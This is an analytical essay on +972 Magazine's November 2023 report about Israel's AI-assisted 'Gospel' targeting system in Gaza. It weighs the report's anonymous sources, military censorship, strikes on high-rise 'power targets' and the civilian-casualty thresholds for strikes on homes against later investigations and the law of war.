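# The November 2023 "mass assassination factory" report on Israel's Gospel targeting system

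## What was published, who the sources were and what they could know

+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* is an investigative article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham about how the Israeli military chose its bombing targets in Gaza in the first weeks of the war that began on 7 October 2023. +972, a nonprofit magazine with a staff of Palestinian and Israeli journalists, and its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call published it on 30 November 2023. Abraham writes that three things "appear to have contributed to the destructive nature" of the war's opening stage: wider permission to bomb non-military targets, looser limits on how many civilians a strike may be expected to kill, and an AI-based system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which combines intelligence data and recommends targets to human analysts. The subheading has no such hedge, and says permissive airstrikes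 and the AI system "have enabled" the army to wage its deadliest war on Gaza. The evidence in the body of the article fits the hedged version better. Two of the three factors are also human decisions that would matter without any AI.

The war began when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel. By the article's figures, they killed more than 840 civilians and 350 soldiers and security personnel, and took around 240 people to Gaza. Israeli airstrikes started the same morning, Israel announced a major operation the next day, and ground operations followed on 27 October, according to the UN Commission of Inquiry's *Detailed findings on the military operations and attacks* (2024). The Israeli military said it dropped 6,000 bombs in the first five days. When the article appeared, on the last day of a week-long truce, the reported Palestinian death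 toll was around 15,000.

The dispute over the article involves three rules of the law of war. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to warn civilians where circumstances allow.

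### The seven sources

Abraham relied mainly on conversations with seven anonymous people who worked, or had once worked, in Israeli intelligence. Among them were air force and military intelligence staff with experience of operations in Gaza. He combined their accounts with testimony, data and documents from Gaza and with official Israeli statements. He lists no internal military document among his evidence.

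Seven sources is a small number for a system of this size. The Targets Administrative Division alone, which the military created in 2019 to produce targets with the help of AI, has hundreds of officers and soldiers. Not every claim has the support of all seven sources.

| Claim | Who makes it | Experience behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, serve to put pressure on civilians | Three sources who planned or carried out such strikes | Earlier wars |
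| Target files on private homes state how many civilians a strike may kill | Five sources | Individual service dates not given |
| Commanders approved hundreds of civilian deaths in an attempt to kill one Hamas commander | "The sources", number not given | The 2023 war |
| The Gospel makes possible a "mass assassination factory" | One former intelligence officer | Service dates not given |
| Staff feel that the number of targets they produce is the measure of their work | One source who worked in the Targets Administrative Division | 2019 or later |
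| The military can now mark the home of any Hamas fighter, whatever his rank | One security official, "to my understanding" | Earlier operations |
| Forces sometimes strike on a rough phone location to save time | One source | The 2023 war |
| Some high-rises came down with residents inside | Palestinian witnesses and videos | The 2023 war |

The groups of three and five add up to more than the seven sources, so at least one person must have spoken about both power targets and the casualty figures.

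In Democracy Now!'s *Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), an interview broadcast the day after publication, Abraham said that all seven sources had taken part in bombing campaigns against Gaza, some in the current war and others in 2014, 2021 or 2022. The three who had worked on power targets had all done so before 2023. "So I know less about the specifics of power targets that are currently bombed," he said, adding that he was assuming that the towers which fell on their residents in October belonged to this class. The article explicitly makes the same assumption. The three sources are therefore good witnesses to why the military hit such buildings in earlier rounds of fighting. Abraham infers that the purpose was the same in October 2023 from their accounts, the military's own use of the term that month, and what witnesses in Gaza described.

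The casualty figures are better supported. Five people confirmed them, and as far as the article shows, their confirmation did not depend on rank or role. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the figures apply to the files behind the current strikes. The title phrase is weaker evidence because it is one former officer's description of the system. It implies that the system favours quantity over quality, which a colleague doing the same work might dispute.

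Abraham said in the interview, "My knowledge is partial," and later, "I don't know everything; I've only spoken to several sources."

### How Abraham finds and checks sources

Abraham had written for both outlets since 2019, mostly about the Israeli occupation of the West Bank, and began covering the inner workings of the military only after 7 October. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a podcast from late 2025, he said that few people write to him and that he looks for sources himself. He asks one acquaintance to refer him to another until he reaches someone with direct knowledge, who may never have thought of speaking to a journalist. He added that some conversations last four to six hours, and that he warns people at the start that most of what they say will not be published.

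In *+972 and Local Call*, a 2025 profile by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, he said that those who agree to talk fall into two groups. Some believe they took part in crimes and want other Israelis to know, while others see nothing wrong with what they did. He said he telephones them and "they just talk", because he is an Israeli with the right accent and does not sound threatening. Readers who suspect anonymous sources of holding a grudge may find the second group more persuasive, since people who approve of their own work have little reason to make it look bad. The November 2023 article does not indicate which of its seven sources belonged to which group.

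Abraham said on the podcast that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a point, often has four or five, and has sometimes had twelve. An authentic document, image or message can be enough with fewer sources. He gave this account two years after the article, but it is a fair standard for judging it. The claim about the purpose of power targets in earlier wars just meets the standard, with three sources, and the claim about casualty figures in the files meets it comfortably. The claims about strikes on rough phone locations and about pressure for numbers inside the Targets Administrative Division each have one quoted source, though Abraham may have had confirmation that he did not print.

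Abraham also told the +972 Magazine podcast that his investigations aim to expose war crimes, and that he adds context and Palestinian voices when a quotation leans too far towards the military's version. He has a personal connection to one of the bombings in the article, an airstrike on 22 October that killed 21 relatives of Ahmed Alnaouq, a Palestinian journalist he calls a close friend. All this is relevant to which facts he selected and how he framed them. It is much less relevant to whether a target file has a line for expected civilian deaths, because a source could have seen that directly.

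Abraham says he uses anonymous sources because his attempts to get people on the record usually fail, and without anonymity there would be no story. This means readers cannot check a source's rank, unit or access.

### The military censor

Israeli law requires news outlets to submit any article that reveals new information about "security issues" to a military censor before publication. The censor can order cuts or ban the article. Outlets may not disclose whether or where the censor intervened in an article. Those that disobey risk fines, closure and the arrest of their staff. Abraham told Democracy Now! that everything he had published on the subject had gone through this vetting.

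As he described the procedure on the podcast, an officer goes through the text by telephone, paragraph by paragraph, and dictates deletions, usually to Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call. To save material, the journalists look for an earlier mention of the same fact, perhaps in a marginal Hebrew magazine, because the censor finds it hard to forbid what is already public. They also collect more testimonies than they need, so that enough remain if the censor cuts two or three. If the cuts would make the story misleading, they can decide not to publish it.

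Rapoport told GIJN that across the whole Israeli press, the censor blocked 613 articles completely in 2023 and interfered in more than 2,700 others, and that both numbers more than doubled in 2024. He was more worried about the many subjects that he and his colleagues "don't even investigate" because they know the censor would stop the story. His example was a later investigation into the military's use of bombs that release lethal gas in tunnels. A limited version came out in January 2024, and the censor allowed a much fuller one only after it emerged that Israeli hostages had died from the gas.

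The censor's job is to protect secrets, not to correct errors, so its clearance of the November 2023 article does not confirm that the article is accurate. Where the article gives little detail, for instance on what data the Gospel takes in, a reader cannot tell whether the sources did not know more or the censor removed what they said. Abraham may also have had more sources on a given point than the article quotes. He believes that the reality is worse than what he can print, and calls that belief an intuition.

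### Four kinds of target, and the military's reply

The sources divided the targets that Israeli aircraft struck in Gaza roughly into four categories:

- tactical targets, which are the ordinary military ones: armed cells, weapon stores, rocket and anti-tank launchers, headquarters, observation posts;
- underground targets, mainly the tunnels that Hamas dug beneath Gaza's neighbourhoods, where a strike can bring down the houses above;
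- power targets (*matarot otzem*), meaning high-rises and residential towers in city centres and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices;
- operatives' homes, or "family homes", which the military destroys in order to kill one resident whom it suspects of belonging to Hamas or to Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

Abraham does not dispute that Israel hit many military targets, and he reports that experts in international law consider such strikes legitimate if they are proportionate. His argument is about power targets and operatives' homes, which in his reading received "particular attention" early in the war. He could cite the military's own published count for power targets, but he had no such figure for homes and no data on how many operatives the strikes on homes had killed or wounded.

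The military's spokesperson replied to the two outlets in general terms and did not address their questions about specific attacks. The spokesperson said the military is committed to international law, "attacks military targets and does not attack civilians", and works to reduce harm to civilians as far as possible. The spokesperson said it had given warnings through more than 25,000 live telephone conversations and millions of recorded calls, text messages and leaflets. The spokesperson also said that Hamas puts its fighters and equipment among civilians, uses civilians as human shields, and fights from hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities.

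On that last point the sources largely agreed with the spokesperson. They said that in many cases Hamas "deliberately endangers the civilian population" and uses force to try to stop people from evacuating. Two said Hamas leaders understand that they gain legitimacy when Israel harms civilians. The former intelligence officers also said that Hamas knowingly exploits the people and buildings above its tunnels. These statements make it harder to dismiss the seven sources as hostile witnesses. A disagreement remains, though, because the same sources said that in most cases no military activity takes place in the private homes that the air force bombs. The human-shield argument explains deaths near a launcher or a tunnel better than it explains a strike on a man asleep at home with his family.

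### Who took the article up

The Guardian published an article on the Gospel by Harry Davies, Bethan McKernan and Dan Sabbagh on 1 December, and the American broadcaster NPR followed on 14 December with *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). Brumfiel wrote that NPR "has not independently verified those claims" and that the military had not responded directly to questions about the Gospel. He could confirm from the military's numbers that the pace of strikes had risen steeply. But he went further than Abraham when he summarized the accusation as being that the military uses the Gospel to "manufacture targets" so that it can keep up the bombardment, "punishing the general Palestinian population". Abraham had linked pressure on the population mainly to power targets, which the military was already bombing in 2014, and the Gospel mainly to operatives' homes.

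*The Algorithmically Accelerated Killing Machine*, an essay on the website of the Society for Social Studies of Science, describes the article as the one investigative report that "stood out" for people who follow the use of algorithms in war.

South Africa cited Abraham's article within a month of its publication, when it began proceedings against Israel at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention on 29 December 2023 (International Court of Justice, *The Republic of South Africa institutes proceedings against the State of Israel*, 2023). In a passage about deaths in homes and residential blocks, South Africa's application (2023) said that Israel was reportedly using AI "to generate up to 100 bombing targets per day", with a footnote to Abraham's article and the Guardian's. In Abraham's article, that figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli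 military, who was describing the eleven-day operation of 2021. The application put it in the present tense. Because an application is one party's allegation, the citation adds no independent confirmation.

Evidence that UN investigators drew on the article is harder to find. The UN Commission of Inquiry, which reports to the Human Rights Council, examined the same campaign up to 31 December 2023 and published its findings in June 2024. It counted media articles among its open sources, but its overview of the bombing of high-rises and apartments cites UN humanitarian updates and not +972. The commission came to its own conclusion that Israel had chosen a strategy "with intent to cause maximum damage, disregarding distinction, proportionality and adequate precautions", as quoted by the news site CounterVortex. It could not enter Gaza, and Israel answered none of its four requests for information.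 The commission listed targeting procedures among the subjects on which it lacked data.

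## Power targets: buildings struck for their effect on the population

Abraham's sources said the military classifies targets by what it hopes to gain from hitting them. It strikes a rocket launcher to deprive Hamas of the weapon. It bombs an operative's home to kill him, so aircraft strike after he has gone in. Planners of strikes on power targets assumed that nobody would be inside. The sources told +972 Magazine that these strikes were meant to shock the population into putting "civil pressure" on Hamas.

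Planners still record a militant link in the file on a power target. One source said the task was to find high-rises with "half a floor that can be attributed to Hamas", perhaps a spokesperson's office or a place where operatives met. The source understood the half floor to be an excuse for wide destruction. From the outside, a power target can look the same as a tower with a real headquarters. The difference is why planners chose the building, so insiders' testimony is valuable but hard to check.

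### From 2014 to 2021

The military first publicly defined power targets in Gaza at the end of the 2014 war, according to +972 Magazine. In the last four days of fighting, it bombed three residential blocks in Gaza City and a high-rise in Rafah. Israel's security establishment said at the time that the strikes were meant to show Palestinians in Gaza that "nothing is immune anymore" and push Hamas towards a ceasefire. That statement is some of the best evidence for the civil-pressure account, because it does not depend on Abraham's anonymous sources. *Israel Leveling Gaza Apartment Blocks, Other Large Buildings*, a report on Antiwar.com, described a 13-storey block hit in those days, which had 43 units, one of them used by Hamas as a "command center", according to Israel. An academic at Gaza's Al-Azhar University, quoted by VINnews, also thought Israel was trying to press Hamas by hitting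 middle-class districts. He expected the strikes to deepen hatred of Israel, but also to make some people ask why Hamas had refused an earlier ceasefire.

In November 2018 the military bombed high-rises, shopping centres and the building of the Hamas-affiliated station Al-Aqsa TV. An air force officer said then that attacking power targets has "a very significant effect on the other side", and that the military had done it without killing anyone. In its more conventional public account, the military said it had struck "four unique strategic assets", according to JNS's *IDF destroys major Hamas assets as rocket barrage challenges air defenses*, which listed the station among high-value targets that included Hamas's intelligence headquarters and weapon stores.

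In May 2021 the military struck nine high-rises as power targets. Human Rights Watch (2021) investigated four towers destroyed or wrecked that month and found no evidence that members of armed groups had a current or long-term presence in any of them, though one businessman said that Hamas had offices of some kind in Hanadi Tower. The best known of the four was Al-Jalaa Tower, which housed the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and about 30 families, and which Abraham's sources said was a power target. The military expanded its explanation for that strike over several days. It first cited "military assets" of Hamas intelligence, then a research and development unit, and by the next day the manufacture of weapons as well. Human Rights Watch also described a recorded call in which a man who said he was from the Israeli military told the owner's nephew that armed groups had fired at Tel Aviv, so "we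 are now going to hit and strike the entire tower". If the recording is authentic, the caller was describing a reprisal. The military did not answer when Human Rights Watch asked about it.

A security source told +972 Magazine that the 2021 strikes were meant to put pressure on Hamas and to give the Israeli public "a victory image". In the source's view, they failed to put pressure on Hamas because it did not care about the buildings or the civilians.

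Abraham traces power targets to the Dahiya doctrine, named after a Beirut suburb that Israel bombed in its 2006 war against the Lebanese group Hezbollah. He attributes the doctrine to Gadi Eizenkot, who later became chief of staff and was a member of the war cabinet in 2023. As Abraham summarizes it, Israel should answer guerrilla groups with disproportionate force against civilian and government infrastructure, to deter them and to make the population demand that they stop. He writes only that the concept of power targets "seems to have emanated from this same logic". Both rely on civilians to restrain an armed group, but he cites no order or planning paper that connects them. The 2014 explanation is better evidence of what the strikes were for.

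### Half of the targets in the first five days

On 11 October 2023 the military said it had struck 2,687 targets since the start of the war. According to +972 Magazine, the military classed 1,329 of them (49.5%) as power targets, including 182 in the Gaza City neighbourhood of Shuja'iyya and 312 in Al-Furqan. It had struck nine power targets in the whole of the 2021 war.

The Times of Israel's *IAF hits Gaza on ‘unprecedented scale’; Strip’s power plant shuts down* (2023) gave the same two totals on the same day, but described the 1,329 as "multi-story buildings containing Hamas assets", such as war rooms. The number is therefore well supported, but it is less clear what was counted. The category may have widened since 2021, when the entire list was nine high-rises. It seems unlikely that more than 1,300 separate high-rises fell in five days, and some of these targets may have been smaller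 buildings or several sites in one block.

In its public statements about the two neighbourhoods, the military does not mention pressure on civilians. It called Al-Furqan a "terror hub" from which Hamas directed attacks, and said it had hit more than 450 targets there in 24 hours, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Israeli Defence Forces report 450 Hamas targets hit in Gaza Strip* (2023).

### The civil-pressure argument

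Abraham does not lay out his case as a formal argument, but the sources' statements add up to one:

1. Planners can find some link to Hamas in almost any tower in Gaza.
2. That link does not justify destroying the whole building.
3. The planners' real aim is to make civilians put pressure on Hamas.
4. So the strike is aimed at civilians, whatever the file says.

A tower of flats with one Islamic Jihad office on the tenth floor, similar to an example one of the sources gave, is not a military objective merely because a file links the office to a militant group. The UN human rights office's *Indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks during the conflict in Gaza* (2024) sets out the legal test. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances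 at the time. An office where fighters direct rocket fire could meet this test. An office for a spokesperson or politicians normally could not, because the law protects officials and media workers who take no part in military operations.

Even if the office qualifies as a military target, the attacker must weigh the harm to flats on the other floors against the military gain, and must use a smaller weapon if that would achieve the same thing with less harm. Human Rights Watch noted that Israeli forces had already shown they could hit single floors. Evacuating the tower removes deaths from the calculation, but the loss of people's homes still counts. The planner cannot include residents' anger at Hamas in the gain, because only military advantages count and this one is political.

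A separate rule in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. Israel is not a party to the protocol, but the rule is widely regarded as binding on all states. Because terror must be the primary purpose, a strike on a real command post does not break the rule merely because it also frightens the neighbours. One source said that felling high-rises "scares the population", which comes close to the forbidden purpose. A wish to show that Hamas had lost control, or to give Israeli viewers a picture of victory, is further from it.

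The argument is strongest where the office has no military use, because the tower is then a civilian building and bombing it is unlawful whatever the motive. Where the office is a working headquarters, the argument depends almost entirely on proving the planners' motive.

The air force and Abraham's sources nearly agree that there was always a link to Hamas. Brigadier General Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said on 11 October that "there is always a military target, but we are not being surgical", as The Jerusalem Post (2023) reported. A source who had carried out earlier strikes on power targets said there would always be a floor associated with Hamas. Tishler's statement therefore does not answer the sources' complaint that the presence of such a floor did not justify destroying the whole building.

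The military answered that complaint in the case of Al-Jalaa by saying that armed groups had occupied several floors, so the entire tower had to come down. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, gives contrary evidence for 2023. It cites two senior Israeli military officials who said that the air force used one-ton bombs to destroy whole office towers even when a smaller munition could have killed the target. The military replied that the rules of war always governed its choice of munitions. A senior official said that it needed heavy bombs to reach tunnels, which would explain their use in some places but not on an office tower with no tunnel under it.

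The claim about the real aim is the weakest for 2023, since the sources who made it knew the tactic only from earlier wars. Israel's goal had also changed. In 2014 it wanted Hamas to accept a ceasefire, and pressure from the population might have helped. In October 2023 its declared goal was to eradicate Hamas, and such pressure could do less to achieve that. Commanders in a hurry to hit as much as possible could have used files on towers without sharing the purpose of the earlier planners who compiled them. Abraham quotes the military's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, as saying on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". This supports the charge of wide destruction but does not show whom the destruction was meant to influence.

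By December the air force's tone had changed. In *Statement by the IAF Chief of Staff*, Tischler (2023; the military's spelling of his name) described "a precise, focused, and process-based campaign" with intelligence-based strikes and efforts to evacuate civilians.

### Emptying a tower before the strike

Before 2023, planners assumed that a strike on a power target would kill no one. A source with deep knowledge of the tactic told +972 Magazine that a total evacuation took two to three hours. Soldiers telephoned the residents, aircraft fired warning missiles at the roof, and staff checked drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. *The Practice of "Roof Knocking" from the Perspective of International Law* (Shemla Kadosh, 2021) dates these rooftop warnings, known as "roof knocks", to the war of 2008–09.

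The four towers that Human Rights Watch studied in 2021 are largely consistent with this. In every case the military telephoned, waited, fired small munitions and then bombed, and nobody was reported dead or injured. The time allowed varied considerably. People in Hanadi Tower had about an hour and a half, while at Al-Shorouk Tower aircraft fired the warning shots only half an hour after the call and dropped the heavy bombs a few minutes later. Byline Times (2021) mentions another building from that war, the seven-floor al-Rawdah, that reportedly received no such warning.

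Tishler told reporters in October 2023 that the military no longer used roof knocks "where there is an enemy", and that the term belonged to "rounds" of fighting, not war. The National's *How Israel moved its own goalposts on civilian deaths in Gaza bombings* (2024) reports that a senior military source said in the same period that short-notice mass evacuation orders would replace them. Kingsley later found that the high command had made roof knocks optional on 7 October itself, and officers said the military rarely used them after that. A named general and a much larger investigation therefore support Abraham's claim that the old precautions had lapsed.

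Israel could hardly have kept following its old evacuation procedure at the new pace. Hitting 1,329 power targets in five days means about 11 an hour. If each evacuation took two to three hours, 22 to 33 would have had to be under way at any moment. Even so, most of these buildings cannot have been full when they were bombed. Gaza's health ministry had counted some 1,055 deaths from all strikes by 11 October, fewer than the number of power targets. That count was incomplete, but it would have been far higher if a thousand crowded towers had been hit. More than 250,000 people had already fled their homes, and others may have received warning calls.

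### Babel, Al-Taj and Al-Mohandseen

Abraham names three residential buildings in which people died in October 2023. Later investigations confirm many deaths in all three, but not his assumption that such buildings were power targets.

The Babel building in Gaza City fell at 2:25 in the morning on 10 October. Abraham reported ten dead, three of them journalists. Witnesses told Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, in an investigation published by The Intercept (2024), that an Israeli officer had telephoned people in the street and told them to clear the nearby Haji Tower, a 12-storey block with media offices. The three journalists went to film that strike from what they took to be a safe distance, beside the six-storey Babel building. The bombs hit Babel instead and killed at least nine people. The military said it had targeted a "facility" used by a senior Hamas member and had warned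 residents of the building and the area. A military spokesperson also told the bureau chief of Agence France-Presse, which had its office in Haji Tower, "We managed to stop the strike thanks to your call". If so, the military had followed its older practice at Haji Tower, calling people and giving them time to leave, while Babel may have been a different kind of target.

Al-Taj, also in Gaza City, collapsed on 25 October. OHCHR verified 105 deaths there, including 47 children, and judged that the air force had probably used several 2,000-pound bombs. It counted seven floors in the building, whereas Abraham had written twelve. OHCHR said that the military had not publicly specified its objective, but Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, matched the building to footage that the military had published as a strike on a "Hamas terror tunnel". That would make Al-Taj an underground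 target in the sources' scheme. Asia News Network (2024) reported that Israel's mission in Geneva called the UN analysis "factually, legally, and methodologically flawed". OHCHR cites Abraham's article, among other sources, for its view that Israel treated Hamas's civil administration and its property as legitimate targets, so the two are not fully independent on that point.

The Al-Mohandseen, or Engineers' Building, stood near the Nuseirat refugee camp, south of the line that Israel had told northerners to cross. Human Rights Watch's *Israeli strike killing 106 civilians apparent war crime* (2024) established that four munitions hit it without warning within about ten seconds on the afternoon of 31 October, when at least 350 people were staying there. The report identified 106 dead, including 54 children. It found no sign of a military target, and Israel has given no explanation. Because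 Israel has stated no target, this is the gravest of the three cases under the rule of distinction, but nobody outside the military can say what class of target the building was in.

### The Gaza City towers of September 2025

Israel began striking Gaza City's high-rises again in September 2025, as it prepared a ground offensive there. Amnesty International's *Israel’s systematic destruction of high-rise buildings must be investigated as war crimes* (2026) documents at least 13 that Israel had levelled by October.

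The military said it struck the towers because Hamas had placed cameras, war rooms, snipers and anti-tank missiles in them, and explosives nearby to use against troops seen on the cameras, according to Axios' *Israel bombs high-rise buildings in Gaza City ahead of massive offensive* (2025). Ynet's *Gaza City tower crumbles in Israeli strike* reported the military's claim that Hamas had used underground facilities at one tower, destroyed on the first day, for ambushes and escape. These tactical reasons are more plausible just before a ground assault than in a purely aerial campaign like that of 2021, since a tall building gives a view over advancing troops. But Amnesty International found that the military posted nearly the same paragraph after each strike, often without naming the building. Amnesty found no evidence of fighters or military activity at the sites at the time. One complex, the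 Italian Tower, was empty and locked when aircraft destroyed it.

Israel was again warning residents before strikes, though often with little time to leave. Residents of Al-Soussi Tower told Amnesty they had 20 minutes, and a man in another block heard from a neighbour that he had five minutes to get out. Israel bombed Mushtaha Tower about two hours after the warning.

Defence Minister Israel Katz was more open about the purpose. On 5 September he linked the strikes to a demand that Hamas accept Israel's terms, and three days later he wrote that Hamas must release the hostages and disarm "or Gaza will be destroyed". Amnesty treats these posts as an admission of collective punishment. They show a minister using the destruction of towers as leverage, much as officials had in 2014, and make it harder to dismiss the sources' account as the theory of a few former officers. But Katz also called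 the buildings "terror towers", and his posts are weaker evidence about October 2023, when he was not defence minister. In March 2026 Amnesty asked the military what it had been targeting in each building, but had received no reply by publication.

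## Expected civilian deaths and the limits placed on them

Target files on private homes include an estimate of how many civilians a strike will kill, whereas the files on high-rises assumed the building was empty. Five of Abraham's sources told +972 Magazine that the estimate appears under "collateral damage" and that intelligence staff know it before the strike.

The estimate of expected civilian deaths is easily confused with three other things. A casualty threshold is an administrative limit, the highest estimate at which officers of a given rank may approve a strike without asking their superiors. Proportionality is a legal judgment, and the law sets no number for it. The toll is the number of people the strike actually kills.

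Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target's file gives an estimate of four civilian deaths, the threshold is five, and the strike kills thirty civilians. The officer who approved the strike kept to the threshold. Whether the strike was lawful depends on the value of the target and on whether the officer had good grounds to believe the estimate. The death toll shows that the estimate was badly wrong, but not that anyone had agreed to thirty deaths.

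### What "Collateral Damage 5" releases

One of Abraham's sources said that when the general directive is "Collateral Damage 5", "we can act on all target files that are five or less". Kingsley later described a scale of four levels, which allow zero, five, ten or twenty civilian deaths per strike. "Collateral Damage 5" seems to correspond to Level One. The table applies the scale to six invented files.

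| Invented target file | Estimate | Level Zero (0) | Level One (5) | Level Two (10) | Level Three (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket store in an orchard | 0 | released | released | released | released |
| Lookout's flat | 3 | – | released | released | released |
| Money changer's house | 5 | – | released | released | released |
| Junior fighter's house | 9 | – | – | released | released |
| Junior fighter's block | 18 | – | – | – | released |
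| Senior commander's block | 60 | – | – | – | – |

Moving from Level One to Level Three releases two more files without any new information about either building. The scale also doesn't account for the target's importance. The lookout's flat passes at Level One, while the commander's block needs approval from above at every level. Somebody still has to judge whether killing a lookout justifies three civilian deaths. According to Kingsley, a group of officers, often including a military lawyer, is usually meant to analyse each planned strike.

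In earlier operations, the target's rank also limited which strikes were approved. A security official who took part in those operations told +972 Magazine that a house marked "Collateral Damage 5" got approval only if the military knew that a senior Hamas commander lived there. The military did not regularly mark junior members' homes for bombing.

### Strikes on homes from 2002 to 2014

In 2002 the Israeli air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing. It killed him, his wife, his 14-year-old daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. The deaths caused an uproar in Israel and abroad.

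A year later Hamas's top officials, including the commander Mohammed Deif, met in a residential building in Gaza. The military chose a quarter-ton bomb despite fears that it would be too weak to kill them, and the officials escaped. The Israeli journalist Shlomi Eldar, whose book +972 Magazine cites, attributes the choice to the Shehade precedent and to concern for the civilians in the building. In July 2024 Israel attacked Deif again, with several missiles, in an area where displaced people were sheltering. Airwars counted between 55 and 150 civilian deaths.

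Israel first openly attacked the family homes of senior Hamas officials in the 2008–09 war. Yoav Gallant, who then headed the military's southern command and was defence minister in 2023, said the aim was to destroy the houses without harming the families, whom the military warned beforehand. By the 2014 war, such strikes had become systematic and far deadlier. According to +972 Magazine, 606 of the Palestinians who died that year belonged to families whose homes Israel bombed, about a quarter of all civilian deaths. An Associated Press investigation found that about 89 percent of those who died in such bombings were unarmed residents. A 2015 UN report called the strikes a potential war crime and "a new pattern".

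Israel was killing whole families in their homes five years before it created the Targets Administrative Division, but it did so far more often in the first five weeks of the 2023 war. According to UN data, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, compared with 20 families in the whole of the 2014 war.

### The orders of October 2023

In November 2023 there was little evidence that junior operatives' homes had become regular targets. It came mainly from the security official quoted above, who was describing current practice only as he understood it. About two months into the war, Just Security noted that Israeli officials had made a similar claim anonymously to The New York Times, saying that the military was now hitting targets it would earlier have thought too minor to justify the risk to civilians.

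This is now one of the best-supported claims in Abraham's article. Kingsley and his colleagues reviewed dozens of military records and checked the orders they describe with officers who knew the contents. They found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians each time. This made Level Three the standard. Officers could now attack a rank-and-file militant at home among relatives and neighbours, not only when he was alone outside. Lookouts also counted as military targets, as did money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds.

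The Israeli military targeted Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, under both the old rules and the new ones. In August 2014 it telephoned two neighbours and fired a warning shot at the roof before bombing his house, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On the evening of 10 October 2023 an aircraft struck his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. The bomb killed him, 20 members of his extended family and at least one neighbour. The military confirmed that it had been aiming at a member of Islamic Jihad but gave no further details, so the estimate of civilian deaths in the target file remains unknown.

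Other reporting gives similar limits for junior fighters. In April 2024, +972 Magazine's sources put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, gave The Washington Post a figure of about 15 in December 2024. +972 Magazine later wrote that it had revealed the limit of 20 "as early as November 2023", but its November 2023 article doesn't contain that number.

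Accounts of the earlier limits differ more. Kingsley reports that in previous wars, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five deaths, he writes, and the limit rarely reached ten. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told The Washington Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant. One of Abraham's sources said "dozens" of civilian deaths were allowed in a strike on a senior official. These figures cannot all describe the same rule, and some may be exceptions. But Kingsley, Mimran and Abraham's source all either describe a large increase in 2023 or give an earlier figure far below the new ones.

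At 10.50 p.m. on 8 October the high command also capped the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger at 500 a day. Twenty-five strikes that each endangered the maximum of 20 civilians would have reached the cap. Since the military hit about 540 targets a day in the first five days, the cap allowed an average of less than one endangered civilian per target. Military officials told Kingsley it was a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. The high command lifted the cap two days after imposing it, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

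On 5 November, the Israeli military tightened the rules, requiring officers to get special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. By late January 2024, they needed it for nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. Mid-ranking officers could still approve most strikes that endangered up to ten civilians, a number far above the usual limit before the war. Abraham's article came out more than three weeks after the November order but does not mention it, so a reader could think that the October rules were still fully in force.

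### Hundreds of deaths for one commander

Abraham's sources also said the command had knowingly approved the killing of hundreds of civilians in an attempt to kill one top Hamas commander. Four officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, occasionally approved strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians to reach a handful of Hamas leaders. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, a later investigation based on accounts from 15 intelligence officers, reports "triple-digit numbers" of authorized deaths. The later evidence supports a figure above 100, but only Abraham's sources described approval for hundreds of deaths in a single strike.

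Three of Kingsley's four officers named Ibrahim Biari as one of the leaders targeted in this way. Biari, a senior Hamas commander, died in a strike in northern Gaza in late October 2023. Kingsley cites an Airwars estimate that the strike killed at least 125 other people. Airwars lists 126 to 143 civilians, including 68 children, and 12 to 24 fighters killed in the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October. Abraham does not name the commander in the case his sources described, and Kingsley does not connect that case with Biari.

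The Israeli military acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October. It said its forces had always fought lawfully, and that the scale of Hamas's attack, its tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians affected how those rules applied. A senior officer added that the leadership had believed Israel faced an existential threat and had also feared an invasion from Lebanon. Fortune (2024) quoted an earlier statement in which the military said it does not strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

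That last statement repeats the legal rule, and a threshold of 20 does not by itself break it. The argument from emergency also has some force, because killing a fighter who might join a second attack within days brings a greater military advantage than killing him in a quiet month. The argument is weaker for bombing a money changer at home with his family, and it became weaker for junior fighters too as the danger of another invasion receded. The legal objection to the order is that it applied one high limit to targets of very different value, which made it easy for an officer to assume that any strike within the limit was proportionate.

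### How officers estimated who was at home

One of Abraham's sources said, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." The military did have detailed knowledge for some strikes. Officers told Kingsley that they sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, and could tell how many floors he had climbed. They also sometimes traced the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. But early in the war officers often lacked the time for this, especially when tracking low-ranking militants.

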